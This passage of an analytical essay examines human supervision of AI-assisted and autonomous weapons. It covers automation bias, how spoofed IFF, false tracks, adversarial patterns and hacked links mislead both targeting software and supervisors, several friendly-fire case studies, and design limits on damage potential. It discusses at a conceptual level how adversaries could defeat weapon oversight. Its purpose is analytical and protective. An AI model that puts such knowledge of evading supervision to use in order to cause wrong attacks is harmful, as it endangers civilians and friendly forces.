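Shortage of time has a similar effect even when the evidence is good. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds per target can check 120 an hour. If the software proposes 600 an hour and the supervisor approves the rest unread, he or she catches 90 per cent of the errors in one-fifth of the cases, or 18 per cent of all errors, and 4.1 per cent of all cases still end in error. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that people formally approve each target the software proposes in American and Israeli targeting,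 but that the number of targets, the pace and the incentives leave too little time for a real review. Much of their evidence comes from press investigations, so it does not establish how long reviewers typically take.

A supervisor can also reject correct results, and a single such mistake could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. In the same 1,000 cases, a supervisor who rejects 5 per cent of the machine's 950 correct answers adds about 48 mistakes, far more than the 5 machine errors that slip through.

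### What each kind of deception takes away

The usefulness of a supervisor depends heavily on how the enemy has misled the weapon:

| Deception | What the supervisor probably sees | What the supervisor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen IFF key | A correct friendly reply | A reason to doubt it, unless somebody has reported the theft |
| Jammed IFF | An unknown aircraft | Evidence of allegiance, and often time to find some |
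| Captured tank | A clear picture of a model the enemy uses | Evidence of who is driving it |
| Decoy | A convincing launcher | Time to notice that nobody ever goes near it |
| Pattern that changes a vehicle's label | An ordinary vehicle with odd markings | Nothing, if a clear picture arrives in time |
| Pattern that hides a vehicle | No alert at all | A reason to look |
| False position for the weapon | A target inside the permitted area | Independent evidence of where the weapon is |
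| False track | A normal-looking track | Independent evidence that the object exists |
| Hacked weapon or network | Whatever the intruder chooses to display | Possibly all four conditions |

A human supervisor has the best chance of catching an error when it is caused by a printed pattern. If a pattern made the drone label an ambulance as a tank, a supervisor with a live picture would see an ambulance and refuse permission to attack. But most of the patterns that researchers have tested outdoors hide vehicles from the software, so the supervisor would get no request to review. The supervisor would have to watch the whole video feed without prompting, which removes much of the reason for using the software.

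Looking at the picture helps a supervisor much less when the equipment has been captured. At the Allied Spirit exercise, human observers repeatedly targeted friendly Czech T-72s, so a supervisor asked to confirm that the drone had found a T-72 might well agree and approve the attack. A report that friendly crews were driving T-72s nearby would be more useful.

A supervisor who can see only a forged track has almost no way to catch the error. When false tracking data showed HMS Defender sailing to Sevastopol, a public webcam in Odesa showed the ship at the dock. An officer with only the tracking data could not have discovered this by studying the ship's reported speed and course.

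An intruder who controls the network may also be able to change the supervisor's display and block the abort order, so the order should travel over a separate link. Jamming can cut off both the supervisor's view and the ability to abort. A drone that continues its attack after losing the link is no longer supervised, even if its operating manual designates a supervisor.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

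A Patriot battery can fire by itself or wait for a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed everyone aboard. Scharre reconstructs both cases.

In late March, a battery's software classed a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. IFF failed to identify the Tornado as friendly. The battery still needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator accepted the software's label and approved the shot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that IFF had "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

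After this, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference probably created the false track, possibly because units had set up their radars in an unusual arrangement. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so switching it to ready also allowed it to fire. The operator either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

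The battery launched a missile that hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Army investigators never established why. The missile's seeker may have locked onto the Hornet after finding no ballistic missile to follow.

The safeguards failed differently in the two cases. In the Tornado case, the operator had a clear chance to refuse but little independent evidence. Brookings, drawing on the Defense Science Board, says the soldiers were not in a position to question the sensor data. Standby mode could have stopped the attack on the Hornet, but the operator switched it off without intending to fire.

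Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in the war, so these two accidents made up 18 per cent of them. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so there was one accident for about every 20,000 sorties.

The two rates differ so much because the sky held many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of error each time could lead to a shootdown. An operator who knew only that the software rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile would have trusted each alert far too much. Brookings notes that automatic fire would have made more sense if Iraq had launched heavy missile attacks. Instead,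 American and allied forces quickly gained control of the air, which lowered the prior odds that any given object was a threat, but the assumptions behind the automation stayed the same.

Army researchers concentrated on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An internal investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question", according to Scharre. In 2004 the general in charge of air-defence artillery asked the Army Research Laboratory to review the accidents because he worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal. The researchers spent much of that year reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train and operate.

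John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he published *Patriot Wars* (2017). He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017). By that standard, the battery that shot down the Tornado had a human in the loop only formally.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) disagrees with explanations that centre on operators or Army culture. He argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the malfunction, which came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. Both explanations can be partly right, because better software lowers the machine's error rate and better training raises the share of errors that people catch. But training cannot give operators a second source of information,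 so even a suspicious crew with only one screen would have had to guess.

The design of the controls also affects whether a supervisor catches an error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The operator of the Patriot that hit the Hornet took an action they understood as preparation, but it worked as an order to fire.

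Neither shootdown involved enemy deception, but both show that trained people may approve a false result that looks normal. A crew cannot tell from the screen whether interference or an enemy created a track, so a deliberate fake of the same quality would probably have worked too. An enemy could also choose when to send it, whereas these errors occurred by chance. The two cases are not evidence of how often an adversary could fool a Patriot crew, or of whether crews who expected deception would be more careful.

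### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. In December 2024 it fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe what happened.

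The carrier's jets had struck targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthi movement there responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders redirected some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The Link 16 data link went down for about three hours.

The cruiser's IFF had also been failing intermittently for weeks. Its main radar was covering less of the sky than usual because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. A shift change then brought in operators who did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

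The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They had tagged the two returning Super Hornets as "unknown", then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. The captain decided to fire, and the crew launched two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed one jet after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

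At about the same time, a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly tracks where someone had reported a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire, and people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear other calls to stop.

The group of ships had evidence that the target was friendly, but it did not reach the person deciding whether to fire. The operators also did not know enough to doubt their equipment. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. To someone who has just started a shift, a broken IFF display can look the same as a working one that shows no reply.

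The investigators did not accept the faults as a full excuse for the decision to shoot, which they found "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also criticised crew members for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns. They thought a better-prepared crew could have caught the error with the information it had.

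Preparation was difficult because the Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. An officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, which suggests that other crews could have faced the same misleading display and that replacing one captain would not have removed the risk.

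### Shootdowns in 2026

Kuwait shot down the three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, and congressional researchers list all three as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), an unnamed American official said that a single pilot had fired three missiles. Another official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

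If that account is right, a pilot made the same mistake three times in one encounter. A person who has settled on a wrong explanation can therefore repeat an error, just as weapons that share software can.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, just after Iranian forces had launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected safely. Two days later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, gave "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft as its first public explanation (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). This assessment is preliminary, and it remains unclear whether anything hit the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

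These reports give no evidence of enemy deception or of a weapon that chose its own target. In both cases, as on the Gettysburg, the mistake came shortly after a drone or missile attack. After such an attack, people have good reason to think the next unknown object is hostile. But friendly aircraft also take off to intercept the drones, which makes it more likely that an unknown object is friendly. Someone with seconds to decide may overlook that possibility.

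### An experiment with West Point cadets

Accidents cannot show how often people catch a machine's errors, because an error that someone catches rarely leads to an investigation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* and describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy by comparing the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some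 advisers were described as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, that advice led the cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

Those figures appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, in rounds where the AI was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the public's followed the wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets still did better, but not necessarily because of military training. They had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, about what guessing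 would produce. The adjustment should account for some of that difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

The experiment counted people as following bad advice only if they changed their answer, so it left out cadets who were already wrong and agreed with the AI. The 8.3 per cent figure therefore does not mean that the cadets caught nearly 92 per cent of the AI's errors.

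Both groups also rejected correct advice, cadets 44.4 per cent of the time and the public 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice, but this may overstate the problem. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, yet their 516 rounds for the cadets are almost exactly the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. The 44.4 per cent may therefore include many cadets who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it.

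The experiment gave supervisors unusually good conditions. Participants committed to an answer before receiving any advice, whereas the Patriot operator started from the machine's label. They also saw the aircraft directly. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, because nobody could verify the advice by eye in those rounds. The experiment therefore comes close to testing a supervisor who has independent evidence. It does not show how a supervisor who sees only a corrupted feed would perform, and it could not test whether people notice a target that the machine has failed to report.

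Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible against ordinary errors but offers little protection against deception, because an adversary who corrupts the system can exploit that trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A long run of correct results therefore leaves a supervisor poorly prepared to notice when an enemy starts forging them.

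### Should a person keep the final decision?

Scharre argues for a human fail-safe because people can adapt when a situation no longer matches what a weapon's designers expected. Software keeps following its instructions in such situations, and an adversary will look for them. A person who must authorise each attack can notice that something is odd and stop the weapon before it attacks again. This argument does not assume that people make fewer mistakes than machines. Scharre would still keep the automation for its speed and reliability, and combine it with human flexibility.

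The argument depends on the supervisor being able to understand what is going wrong. Scharre himself gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A repair tag covered the light showing that a cooling valve was closed, and operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve. Because another indicator failed, they did not find a stuck valve for two hours and 20 minutes. They were reacting quickly to the information they had. A supervisor of a deceived weapon may have only seconds to find the fault while an enemy tries to hide it.

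In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former US Army Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos describes a mistake in which no machine made the decision. It happened during a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

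Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he still wants a person to make the decision. He argues that close ground combat requires judgments about intent and context that software cannot make. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean. The friendly-fire shootdowns over the Red Sea and Iraq are a reason for caution even there, because forces misidentified friendly aircraft in clear skies.

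People can also reject a machine's correct result. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing its passengers. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft and that the crew overrode it under extreme stress, but Ding includes the disaster among accidents in which software development choices played a central part.

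Software that can warn against an attack may therefore be more useful than software that only recommends targets. On the Gettysburg, software that compared the ship's tracking data with the rest of the group's might have warned the captain that others were tracking the supposed missiles as friendly aircraft. This would have required a working connection between the ships, and Link 16 had been unreliable all evening. The crew would also have had to distinguish the warning from false ones caused by faulty equipment, and a crew that sees false warnings every few minutes will learn to dismiss them all.

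The software can find a contradiction only if its sources disagree. Ramos's intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all agreed, so a program that compared only those reports would have found no contradiction. A reliable position for every friendly soldier could have revealed the mistake, because it would not have depended on what anyone thought they saw through a scope. But an enemy who has also corrupted the position reports can cause the software to confirm the human's mistake.

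Armies can make approval more than a formality by having the supervisor record a judgment from the raw picture before the software shows its label, as the cadets did. The weapon could then hold fire if the judgment and the label disagree. This takes time that a ship under missile attack may not have, but a drone crew hunting a tank can often wait another half-minute, especially if they can use it to call the nearest friendly unit on a separate radio.

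## Limiting the harm from a wrong classification

Some deceptions will get past both the software and any supervisor, so armies also need to limit what a deceived weapon can do before somebody stops it. Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between the start of a failure and its correction. This depends on the warhead, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition, the distance the weapon can travel and the time correction takes. A very reliable weapon can still have a high damage potential, because damage potential does not depend on how likely the failure is.

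To correct a failure, someone has to notice it, work out what to do and get an order to the weapon. If the weapon has no communications link, it can keep failing until it runs out of ammunition or fuel.

### The same seeker in different weapons

Scharre compares radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same seeker, the sensor and software that find the target. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar for it to be useful. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours before diving into a radar. A reusable drone with several missiles, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, might stay up for 8 to 24 hours.

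| Weapon | Time in the air | Attacks per flight | How people can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | 1 | Check the radar before firing, and fire no more |
| Harpy | Over 2.5 hours | 1 | Choose the area, and launch no more |
| Reusable drone that needs approval | 8 to 24 hours | Several | Refuse the next attack |
| Reusable drone that needs none | 8 to 24 hours | Several | Choose the area, and recall the drone if a link works |

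Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has altered the seeker's target library so that it treats a type of friendly radar as hostile, and that a searching weapon comes across such a radar once every five hours on average. A HARM would then have at most a 1.5 per cent chance of meeting one, and a Harpy a 39 per cent chance. The reusable drone would meet one or two in eight hours and could attack each of them. The HARM figure is an overestimate, because its seeker looks at a small area for only part of the flight.

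The crew firing a HARM can check whether the target radar stands next to houses, while whoever launches a Harpy can only judge how risky it is to attack radars in the area as a whole.

Reusable armed drones create another danger. Commanders might send one to patrol a tense border, whereas they would not send a Harpy on patrol because they cannot recover it. If the drone mistook a harmless radar for a threat, or attacked an enemy radar that nobody had meant to attack yet, it could start a war.

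### Attack rate, ammunition and fleet size

Suppose, for illustration, that a deceived drone attacks a wrong target once every two minutes and its operators stop it after ten. It could make five wrong attacks, or four if it carries only four munitions. If 50 drones have the same flaw and all meet the same deception, they could make 200. In general:

wrong attacks = drones deceived × the smaller of (minutes until correction ÷ minutes per attack) and munitions per drone

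Stopping the drones after eight minutes instead of ten would make no difference, because they would already have used all their munitions. Stopping them after four minutes would halve the total to 100. Loading each drone with only two munitions would have the same effect without requiring a stop order.

Many of the autonomous drones reported in Ukraine are single-use, so each can make at most one wrong attack. Each is therefore less dangerous than Scharre's reusable drone, but armies can launch single-use drones in large numbers. Two hundred of them could make up to 200 wrong attacks, the same number as 50 drones with four munitions each. For this reason, Scharre asks armies to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do when operating at the same time.

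### Shared flaws and scattered mistakes

Suppose an enemy has a 2 per cent chance of deceiving each of 50 drones on any given day. If the drones fail independently, the enemy will deceive one a day on average, and five or more on only about one day in 300. If they all share one flaw, the enemy will deceive none of them on 98 days out of 100 and all 50 on the other two. The average is one drone a day in both cases, so an army that plans for the average will be unprepared for 200 wrong attacks in ten minutes if the drones share a flaw.

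A shared flaw is also harder to discover beforehand. A 30-day trial would almost certainly reveal the scattered failures, but it would have a 55 per cent chance of missing a shared flaw. In practice an enemy who knows about the flaw will choose when to strike, and can stay quiet during the trial and wait until as many drones as possible are in the air.

Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake together. But people with the same training or information can make the same errors, as soldiers in Germany did when they kept targeting friendly T-72s.

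Human mistakes can also continue for a long time. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that advises the Navy, describes an attack near the Iraqi city of Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003. One company of US Marines had crossed a bridge without another company knowing, and the pilots of American A-10 aircraft were told that no friendly forces were north of it. The A-10s made at least eight attacks in about 20 minutes, close to the drone's rate in the example. When the Marines tried to retreat over the bridge, the other company told the pilots not to let them across. At least ten Marines died before anyone suspected friendly fire.

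A pilot carried out every attack, yet the error lasted 20 minutes. It stopped when people realised what was happening, and it did not spread to every A-10 in Iraq. The Army was likewise able to put all its Patriot batteries on standby after one shot down the British Tornado. Scharre thinks the Patriot could have repeated that error many times if nobody had been able to halt it, since friendly aircraft kept flying past. The day after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft, without killing anyone. Nine days later the Hornet was shot down despite the standby order, so correcting one failure does not remove the others.

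### Limits on target type, area and time

CNA notes that in 2017 the International Committee of the Red Cross named limits on a weapon's tasks, target types, surroundings, time frame and movement as elements of human control. Armed forces still set most of these limits themselves, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate for a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

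Limiting a weapon to certain target types works best where civilians and friendly forces have nothing similar. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from the Cold War that was anchored to the ocean floor and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It did not target ships on the surface, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were and avoided them.

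A type limit stops a weapon from attacking an object that a deception has made it label as a type not on its target list. For example, a drone that may attack only tanks will not attack an ambulance that an enemy has made its software label a "truck". The limit does not help with captured tanks, and an enemy who learns the list can move troops in vehicles that are not on it. It also does not protect bystanders. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was aiming at propane tanks and killed three people sheltering close by, as Staples (2026) recounts in *The AI drone that killed on its own*.

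An area limit prevents harm from false tracks and decoys outside the boundary, because the drone may not attack anything there. A weapon that searches a larger area tends to encounter more friendly or civilian objects that it might attack by mistake. This risk helped to end LOCAAS, an American weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search about 160 km² for anything in its target library. The tests succeeded, but Work says that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

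False navigation signals can shift the area the weapon searches. An enemy who works out the area's boundary can stay outside it, or put a decoy inside it beside a building the attackers would not want to hit.

Limiting how long a weapon can search reduces the harm from deceptions that depend on old information. If a unit captures eight tanks at noon, a drone that stopped searching at 11.45 cannot attack them. A time limit also restricts how far the weapon can travel. Russia's V2U can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. If its software allowed only ten minutes of searching, it could cover 10 km instead of 60. An enemy can still hide until the time runs out. A weapon that sets its clock by satellite signals might also accept a false time, so the limit should run on an internal timer that starts at launch.

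Tight limits on area and time can make up for loose limits on ammunition. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. Judged by ammunition alone, its damage potential would be very high. But it normally covers an area of about 460 by 150 metres, and the munitions attack within seconds of release, so they have little chance of straying into friendly forces. If the crew has the wrong coordinates, however, all 40 will search the wrong place before anyone has time to stop them.

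### Limiting the number of attacks

Capping the number of attacks limits the harm from a wrong classification whatever caused it, so it is the best protection against a deception that the designers did not foresee. The cap is also easy to enforce by restricting how many munitions a drone carries.

An enemy can exploit the limit on attacks by using decoys. In the earlier example of 10 real launchers and 30 dummies, only 27 per cent of the drone's attacks would hit a real launcher. If commanders allowed it two attacks, it would destroy about half a real launcher on average, and the enemy could protect the real ones by building more dummies.

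A limit of one attack per drone still allows a fleet of 50 drones to make 50 wrong attacks. To enforce a limit across the fleet, the drones would have to keep count over a shared link, which the enemy could jam or fill with false messages.

Stock exchanges face a similar problem with trading software and use circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price drops too fast. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that war has no outside authority to call a halt, so armies have to build their own circuit breakers.

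Commanders could do this without a link by launching in waves. If they sent the 50 drones in five groups of ten and checked the results of the first group before launching the next, they could discover the flaw after 40 wrong attacks instead of 200. They would need another way to see what the drones had hit, such as the piloted drones that reportedly flew over the area after Ukraine's test near Bakhmut. They would also give up surprise and the chance to overwhelm the defences. An enemy could also leave the first groups alone and deceive a later one, so success in one wave is weak evidence that the next is safe.

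### Holding fire when evidence conflicts

A weapon can hold fire by default when its sources disagree. If its camera detects a tank where a friendly radar reports open ground, or the label keeps changing between "tank" and "bus", it does not attack. This prevents many of the attacks that jammed IFF replies, forged tracks and printed patterns would otherwise cause, provided that another source contradicts them. It does not help with a captured tank, since every source may correctly report a T-72 in an area full of enemy T-72s.

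An enemy can exploit the rule by using odd markings, partial jamming or a few contradictory tracks to keep the evidence from agreeing, without having to convince the weapon of anything false. If the enemy can do this for 16 of 20 tanks, the drone will attack at most 4. An army whose drones keep returning with all their weapons unused will be tempted to relax the rule, and the enemy could then switch to faking a target.

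Designers can reduce this weakness by having the weapon check a doubtful target again before abandoning the attack. A drone could approach from a different side, wait for the next IFF reply or ask a person, as long as it has the fuel and a working link. It could also record where the evidence conflicted, because a stretch of road where this happens repeatedly may be where the enemy is most active.

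Whether holding fire is the right default depends on how bad each mistake would be. The tank hunter in the earlier example should attack only when the odds that a target is hostile exceed 10 to 1. But if a ship's crew considers letting a missile through ten times as bad as shooting down a friend, it should fire whenever the odds that a target is a missile exceed 1 to 10. If the crew had to hold fire when in doubt, an enemy could create doubt to keep the ship from defending itself.

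The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases, limits how much caution weakens its defense by holding fire only near friendly aircraft. Its software draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft it tracks, and a person also checks every target before the system fires. This protects aircraft well against ordinary mistakes. But a false friendly track would create a sector with no aircraft in it, and the system would be less likely to shoot down any rocket passing through.

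### Approving the first attack of a series

Approving every attack takes a lot of people. Work points out that the CBU-105 would need 40 operators, one for each small munition, and each would have only seconds to decide. A compromise is to have a person approve the first attack in a series and let the weapon continue against similar targets.

Suppose a pattern has made 50 drones label ambulances as tanks, and each drone has four munitions. A supervisor with a clear picture catches 90 per cent of the errors, and refusing one attack cancels all of that drone's attacks. The supervisors would review only 50 pictures and stop 45 drones. The other 5 would make 20 wrong attacks, instead of the 200 that would happen without review.

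But the enemy may be able to ensure that the first target is real. If each drone meets a real tank first, the supervisors will approve all 50 series correctly, and the drones could then make 150 wrong attacks. Also requiring approval for a randomly chosen later attack would make this deception harder, because the enemy could not tell which later target a supervisor would see.

A pause after the first attack can also reveal an error, because people behave differently after an explosion. In February 2010 American forces in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province watched a small convoy through a drone's camera for about three and a half hours and concluded that it was hostile. Helicopters then attacked it, but their crews stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothing, which Afghan women often wore, running from the vehicles. CNA puts the toll at 23 civilian casualties. A weapon programmed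 to continue through a series of attacks would have kept firing.

### What a weapon does when it loses contact

Jamming can remove the supervisor at any point, so designers have to decide in advance what happens next. Scharre describes three kinds of rule for an uncrewed vehicle:

- Fail-safe: it attacks only targets that people have already approved, and cannot use lethal force to defend itself.
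- Fail-dangerous: it attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- Fail-deadly: it may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

Under a fail-safe rule, an enemy who jams the link can stop the weapon from attacking new targets but cannot make it choose a wrong one. A fail-dangerous weapon can defend itself against capture, but an enemy could provoke it, for instance by making a friendly aircraft's approach look like an attack.

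Fail-deadly behaviour gives the enemy the most to exploit. The enemy can jam the link to remove the supervisor, then present false targets to a weapon that has permission to attack them. Whenever the enemy can cut the link, the weapon has the same damage potential as an unsupervised one. Armies may still choose this setting where they expect no friendly forces or civilians, because a weapon that stops under jamming could lose them a battle.

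A weapon can keep going and still be fail-safe in Scharre's sense. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a small drone that locks onto a target and continues after losing its signal. If a person picked the target, the drone is following a fail-safe rule. Its main remaining error is to switch to something beside the target, and it can do that only once.

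A weapon that no longer responds to commands can cause trouble even if it never fires. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog. Friendly units would have to keep away from wherever it might be.

### The communications dilemma

A communications link lets people refuse an attack, recall a weapon or send it a new list of captured vehicles. In April 1999 two American F-15E crews went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia, at coordinates from their headquarters. One crew released a bomb they could steer using its camera. Twelve seconds before impact the picture grew clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they steered the bomb into an empty field. According to the account that Scharre quotes, the video later showed an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. A bomb without a link would probably have flown to those coordinates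 and hit the church.

The enemy can jam the same link, try to take it over, or use its signals to find the operator. They may also learn from what it transmits. The footage of the drone that continued after losing its signal came from the Russians, who had intercepted its video feed.

These risks are a main military argument for autonomy, and the war in Ukraine has made that argument much stronger. When jamming cuts a drone's connection to its operator, AI becomes vital for guiding it to its target, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s drone innovation reversed Russia’s momentum*. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, reports that Ukraine adopted AI targeting on a large scale in short-range drones from 2025 and in medium-range ones in 2026, which largely solved a problem that had made some volunteers despair of the drone campaign. The enemy has no control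 link to jam on a drone such as the V2U, which works without one.

Work also argues that if armies had to supervise every weapon in real time, commanders might turn to unguided weapons, which nobody can stop after firing either. Half the American bombs dropped over Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. A rule that forbade unsupervised guided weapons but allowed such bombs could increase the harm to civilians that it was meant to prevent.

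The argument is convincing for the last part of a flight, after a person has chosen the target. It is weaker for letting a weapon choose, because a drone can get most of the protection against jamming by locking onto a target that somebody else picked. The difference is not always clear in practice, for example if an operator picks an airfield and the software picks the aircraft. Ukrainian officials describe long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and use AI to identify military equipment in live video, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

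Armies also have options between a full video link and no link. Scharre notes that capable forces can use jam-resistant radios with limited range and bandwidth. A still picture of the target needs little of either, so a person in a nearby vehicle or aircraft could approve attacks while the drones flew ahead. That puts people closer to the fighting and requires equipment that may cost more than a cheap drone. The Pentagon could have eased the worry about long searches by giving LOCAAS a data link, but Work says the link would have added costs and new vulnerabilities.

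Removing the link also does not make a weapon safe from hacking, because an intruder can still reach it during maintenance. Scharre thinks it is usually less risky to keep people in contact with the weapon. In the 50-drone example, suppose operators with a link would stop the compromised drones after four minutes and 100 wrong attacks, while drones without a link would make 200. If the link doubles the chance of a compromise from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected number of wrong attacks is 2 in both cases. Removing the link would reduce the expected harm only if it cut the chance of compromise by more than half.

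This calculation fails if the intruder can use the link to block the stop order, because the drones would then make 200 wrong attacks even with the link. Designers can reduce the danger by allowing the link to cancel attacks in flight but not to add targets or enlarge the area. Somebody who takes over the link can then stop a drone from attacking but cannot make it attack its own side. This restriction also prevents the rightful operators from giving the drone new targets in flight.

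### Safeguards before and after the decision to fire

CNA argues that the debate focuses too much on who decides to fire. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, even though people made those decisions. CNA therefore recommends a "safety net" across the whole process of using a weapon, from testing and planning to learning from mistakes.

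Its account of the Hornet that a Patriot shot down in 2003 shows several earlier opportunities to catch the error. In this version the software misclassified the Hornet itself as a ballistic missile, whereas Scharre describes a false missile track that had nothing to do with the aircraft. An American radar aircraft was tracking the Hornet and reporting it as friendly, but the Patriot system did not connect that report with its own track. Planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base, and the crew did not consult a higher headquarters, which might have known more. The radar report, a return corridor or headquarters could each have supplied independent evidence before the operator touched a switch.

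CNA's best evidence comes from Afghanistan after 2009. Commanders there began to study normal civilian life in an area before operations and to plan alternatives to heavy weapons, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties caused by international forces fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Much else about the war changed in those years, so the new procedures may not explain the whole decline.

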